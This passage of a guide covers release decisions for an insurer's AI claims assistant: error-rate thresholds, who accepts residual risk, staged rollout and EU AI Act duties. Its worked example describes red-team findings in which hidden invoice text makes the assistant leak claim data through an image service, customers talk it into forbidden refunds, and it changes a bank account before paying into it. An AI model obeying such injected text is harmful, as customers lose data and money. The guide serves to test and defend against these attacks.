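In the earlier example, a false promise costs €60 on average (€3,000 for one customer in 50). If the insurer can accept a loss of €300 a day, it can accept at most five false promises a day. At 50,000 conversations a day, that is a rate of 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000.

The insurer is unlikely to prove that before launch. Suppose claims handlers read replies to 3,000 real customer questions, which takes about 100 hours at two minutes each, and find no false promises. The true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. That rate is good enough for 5,000 conversations a day but not for 50,000, so the insurer should start with part of its traffic.

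The team should also set the number of test runs in advance. Suppose an assistant answers 0.5% of questions incorrectly and must answer 300 questions without an error to pass. It has a 22% chance of passing on a single run. If the team repeats the test with fresh questions until the assistant passes, the chance of a pass within five runs is 72%, even if the assistant hasn't improved. The team should therefore keep failed runs in the record and repeat the test only after a repair.

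*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging agents by how they reached a result as well as by the result itself. Its measures include broken constraints and the completeness of the record. If testers got no forbidden refunds but the payment tool rejected 40 forbidden requests, the insurer depends entirely on that tool to block them. The insurer could set a limit on such near misses and require the log to contain every tool call from the test.

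A criterion can prove flawed, for instance because it counts harmless replies as violations. The insurer should be able to change it, but only with a written reason and the approval of whoever accepts the remaining risk. The final report should give the results under both the original and the revised criterion.

### Findings that nobody can fully fix

Some findings will remain after the repairs, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hidden instruction. The insurer can limit the damage, switch off the feature or accept the risk. Limiting the damage works when the loss is money and software can cap it. Switching off the feature makes sense when customers have another way to do the same thing, and it requires removing the tool, not just telling the model not to use it.

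The insurer should not accept a known, repeatable leak of customers' personal data, even if it rarely occurs in tests. Customers would bear most of the harm, and the company can't waive their legal rights for them.

Small findings can do more harm together, so one person should read the whole list of accepted findings and ask which ones an attacker could combine. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a vulnerability that does no direct harm, such as one that exposes a system's internal workings, can help an attacker carry out another attack. Leaked system instructions may only be embarrassing, for example, but if they describe how the assistant decides on refunds, they could help someone exploit a second accepted finding.

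Whenever a company accepts a risk, it should record in writing the finding, the estimated loss and its upper limit, the control that keeps the loss down, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. The acceptance should expire, say after 90 days, or earlier if the model or a relevant tool changes, so that a temporary exception doesn't easily become permanent.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

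The product owner, the manager responsible for the assistant's features and launch date, usually knows the assistant best and should present the case for launching. But the product owner gains from an early launch, while customers, the claims department and the company as a whole bear any losses. A product owner who has spent a year on the assistant may also honestly underestimate its faults.

The decision should therefore rest with someone who is accountable for the losses. The insurer could let its chief risk officer accept financial risks with an upper estimate of €100,000 a year or less, and send larger ones to the board's risk committee. The head of legal would also have to agree wherever customers' rights are involved. In a small company without a risk officer, another director could countersign.

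Moving the decision away from the product owner can create the opposite bias. People rarely blame a risk officer for a launch that came too late, so refusing is safer for that officer's career. To balance this, the product owner should state in writing what the company loses with each month of delay, for example in staff hours, and the risk officer should give reasons for a refusal. The Japan AI Safety Institute's process also includes a stakeholder review before testers prepare their final results. At the insurer, the claims and customer service departments could use such a review to dispute a severity rating but should not be able to remove a finding.

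### The insurer's decision

Suppose three findings are still open when the insurer's managers meet. The results are invented.

| Finding | Latest result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice sends claim data out through an image service on the permitted list | 2 of 50 tries | Blocks launch |
| Customers talk the assistant into refunds that the rules forbid | 12 of 400 independent conversations | Accepted, with the refund cap lowered from €200 to €50 |
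| The assistant changes the bank account on file, then pays a refund into it | 4 of 50 tries | Deferred, with the account-change tool removed |

The developers had blocked external images, but the outside testers found that the insurer's image-resizing service forwards requests to any address. The leak is critical on the insurer's severity scale. The product owner proposes launching without file uploads. That would close one route for hidden text, but employees' claim notes also reach the prompt, and some of them contain text copied from plumbers' emails. The resizing service therefore has to stop forwarding requests before any customer sees a reply.

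The insurer had decided in advance to accept at most €150 a day in forbidden refunds, based on the upper end of the estimated range. Attacks succeeded in 12 of 400 conversations, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 1.7% and 5.2%. If 50 attackers a day try once each, the upper estimate of the daily loss is €520 with a €200 refund cap and €130 with a €50 cap.

The calculation assumes each attacker tries only once. With three tries each, the upper estimate at the lower cap would be about €370. The chief risk officer therefore requires the payment software to send all further requests from a customer to staff after one refused refund. If the estimate of 50 attackers is right, the accepted risk is then at most about €47,000 a year. At the old cap it would have been €190,000, which only the board's committee could accept.

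Suppose 100 honest refunds a day fall between €50 and €200, and each takes a claims handler five minutes. The lower cap would then add about eight hours of work a day, or €330 at €40 an hour. At the measured rate of 3%, it would save only €225 a day, less than it costs. The risk officer still prefers the lower cap because the number of attackers is a guess. If someone posts a working method online, the number could rise from 50 to 500, and the cap would save €2,250 a day. The insurer can raise the cap once it has seen how many attackers there are.

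Customers can already change their bank account on the insurer's website, where they confirm the change by phone. Removing the tool for this from the assistant means they spend a few more minutes making the change. The developers can bring the tool back once the payment software holds refunds to newly changed accounts and testers have tried to get around that fix.

The launch therefore waits for the image service, while the other two findings need only changes that the developers can make in a day.

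### How different numbers would change the decision

| If the result had been | The insurer would |
|---|---|
| No leak in 50 tries, but the image service still forwards requests | Still block the launch, because another wording might work |
| The service no longer forwards anything, but the model obeys the hidden text in 7 of 50 tries | Treat this route as closed, and keep testing other ways out |
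| 1 forbidden refund in 400 conversations | Keep the €200 cap, since the upper estimate is about €140 a day |
| 60 forbidden refunds in 400 conversations | Switch off refunds, since even a €50 cap gives an upper estimate of about €470 a day |
| 500 attackers a day, with the original 12 in 400 | Have staff approve every refund, since the upper estimate at €50 is €1,300 a day |
| 3 false promises in 3,000 replies | Start with 1% of customers and stay there until a repair, because the true rate could be about 0.26% |

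The number of successful attacks matters a great deal for refunds but hardly at all for the data leak. A lower refund cap can keep losses small even when attacks often succeed, but no similar limit would make a stolen claim history harmless.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

A staged release limits how many customers a missed fault can affect while the insurer gathers evidence that no test copy can provide.

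| Stage | What is running | What halts it | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, two weeks | The assistant receives copies of 5,000 real conversations a day; customers see none of its replies, and software rejects all its actions | A lookup returns another customer's claim | Claims handlers agree with at least 98% of its proposed refund decisions |
| 1% of customers, four weeks | About 500 conversations a day, with refunds up to €50 | Two forbidden refunds in one week | Staff have answered every complaint on time, and the assistant refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate requests |
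| 10% of customers, at least eight days | About 5,000 conversations a day | Four confirmed false promises in one day | No confirmed false promise in about 39,000 conversations |
| All customers | 50,000 conversations a day | Forbidden refunds average over €150 a day for a week | |

A confirmed leak of personal data halts any stage. So does a monitoring failure, because the insurer would otherwise be increasing traffic without seeing the results.

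**Shadow run.** The insurer can start this stage while developers repair the image service, provided that staff read the replies as plain text and no browser loads the images. Its lawyers must first agree that it may send real customers' messages to the model provider for this purpose. The main weakness of a shadow run is that customers respond to the human employee's messages rather than to the assistant's. The first reply is a fair test, but after that the real conversation may have little in common with the one the assistant would have had. Attackers don't respond to the assistant either, so a fortnight without incidents is little evidence that it can resist refund fraud.

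**At one percent**, the insurer should choose the customers at random, because volunteers are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average policyholder. Each customer should stay in the same group, so that nobody gets the assistant one day and a human the next. At the upper estimate of 5.2%, two forbidden refunds would occur by chance in only about one week in 70, so a second one in the same week probably means that the estimate was too low or that attackers have sought out the new assistant.

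**At ten percent**, the insurer tries to show that false promises occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 conversations without a false promise if reviewers caught every violation. With a model judge that errs as often as FAR.AI's, the number rises to about 39,000, and claims handlers have to read about 900 harmless conversations that the judge wrongly flags. This criterion is strict, since an assistant with a true rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, would pass on the first count only about 22% of the time. If the insurer finds this too slow, it can accept less certainty, but it should decide that before the count starts.

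The duty engineer can halt a stage alone, as in an incident. Moving to the next stage requires the chief risk officer's signature, so that a product owner under pressure can't expand the release unilaterally.

Launch stages often miss slow or seasonal harm. The leak in the earlier example was discovered after three months, when a four-week stage would have been long over. An assistant that did well in a calm October may do badly in January, when a storm brings thousands of questions about flood exclusions.

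### Legal roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "provider" differently from most engineers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

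An insurer that builds an assistant on a rented model and puts its own name on it is both the provider and the deployer of that assistant. The model's supplier has separate duties for general-purpose models. If the insurer instead used a finished chatbot that a vendor had put on the market under the vendor's name, the insurer would normally be only a deployer.

The table shows the position in December 2026.

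| Rule | Status | Model provider | Insurer with its own assistant | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Binding | May not supply such systems | May not supply or use them | 2 February 2025; one further ban from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Binding | Must support its staff's knowledge of AI | The same | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since 27 July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Binding | Must document the model and inform companies that build on it | No duty, unless it provides such a model itself | 2 August 2025 |
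| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Binding | Only for its own chatbots | Must build this into the assistant | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | Binding | For its own systems | Must mark the assistant's output, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems | Binding | Only if it also provides or deploys one | Duties as provider and as deployer, if the use is high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
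| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Suggested actions | Suggested actions | Published in July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Can seek certification | Can seek certification | Published in December 2023 |

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July. It also softened the duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support it among their staff but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a certain level.

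Customers must be told at the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission wants companies to interpret that exception narrowly, so the insurer should tell customers in the chat window rather than rely on it. The insurer should also ask its model provider whether it supplies a suitable technique for marking generated text. Breaching these transparency duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement.

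Deployers also have some transparency duties. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. They must also tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, which could matter if the insurer added a voice service that tried to detect distress in bereaved customers.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists recruitment software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act, the full list, also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes and pays small refunds probably falls outside that list, though the insurer's lawyers should confirm this. If the insurer later let the assistant help set life insurance premiums, the high-risk duties would apply from 2 December 2027.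 For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028.

The duties of a provider are heavier than those of a deployer. *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the amended Act, lists a conformity assessment before launch, an EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking and registration among the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's:

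- It must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
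- It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

A financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law. The insurer therefore doesn't need a second system, but it still has to include the assistant in its existing one.

These rules mostly do not apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date until someone significantly changes its design. Few companies should rely on this exemption for a generative AI application, because a new model or tool could count as such a change.

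### Guardrails and test data in the amended Act

The regulation of July 2026 also bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system is not intended for this still breaches the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists runtime prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A guardrail that nobody has tested with attacks is unlikely to meet that standard. The insurer needs to consider this ban only if its assistant can create or edit images.

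Testers need legal advice before they try to produce abuse material, even if only to test a safeguard. The introduction mentions red teaming as a legitimate activity, but the exception for it depends on a defence under national law.

The regulation also lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The insurer's planned fairness test uses invented customers with different names, so it probably doesn't need this permission.

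### Voluntary standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

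ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. An outside body can certify a company against it, which may help the insurer win over a business partner. However, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it doesn't give the insurer the legal presumption of conformity.

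NIST AI 600-1 is a free profile for generative AI that accompanies the agency's general *AI Risk Management Framework*. According to NIST's page on the framework, its use is voluntary and version 1.0 is under revision. The profile is more specific about launch decisions. It suggests go/no-go thresholds, a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, a way to deactivate it, and independent evaluations in proportion to the risks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers who report serious dangers to the public. NIST notes that not every action suits every company, so the insurer should record which ones it left out and why.

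Either document can become binding if the insurer promises in a contract to follow it. Neither replaces the product tests, because a company with a certified management process can still have an assistant that pays forbidden refunds.
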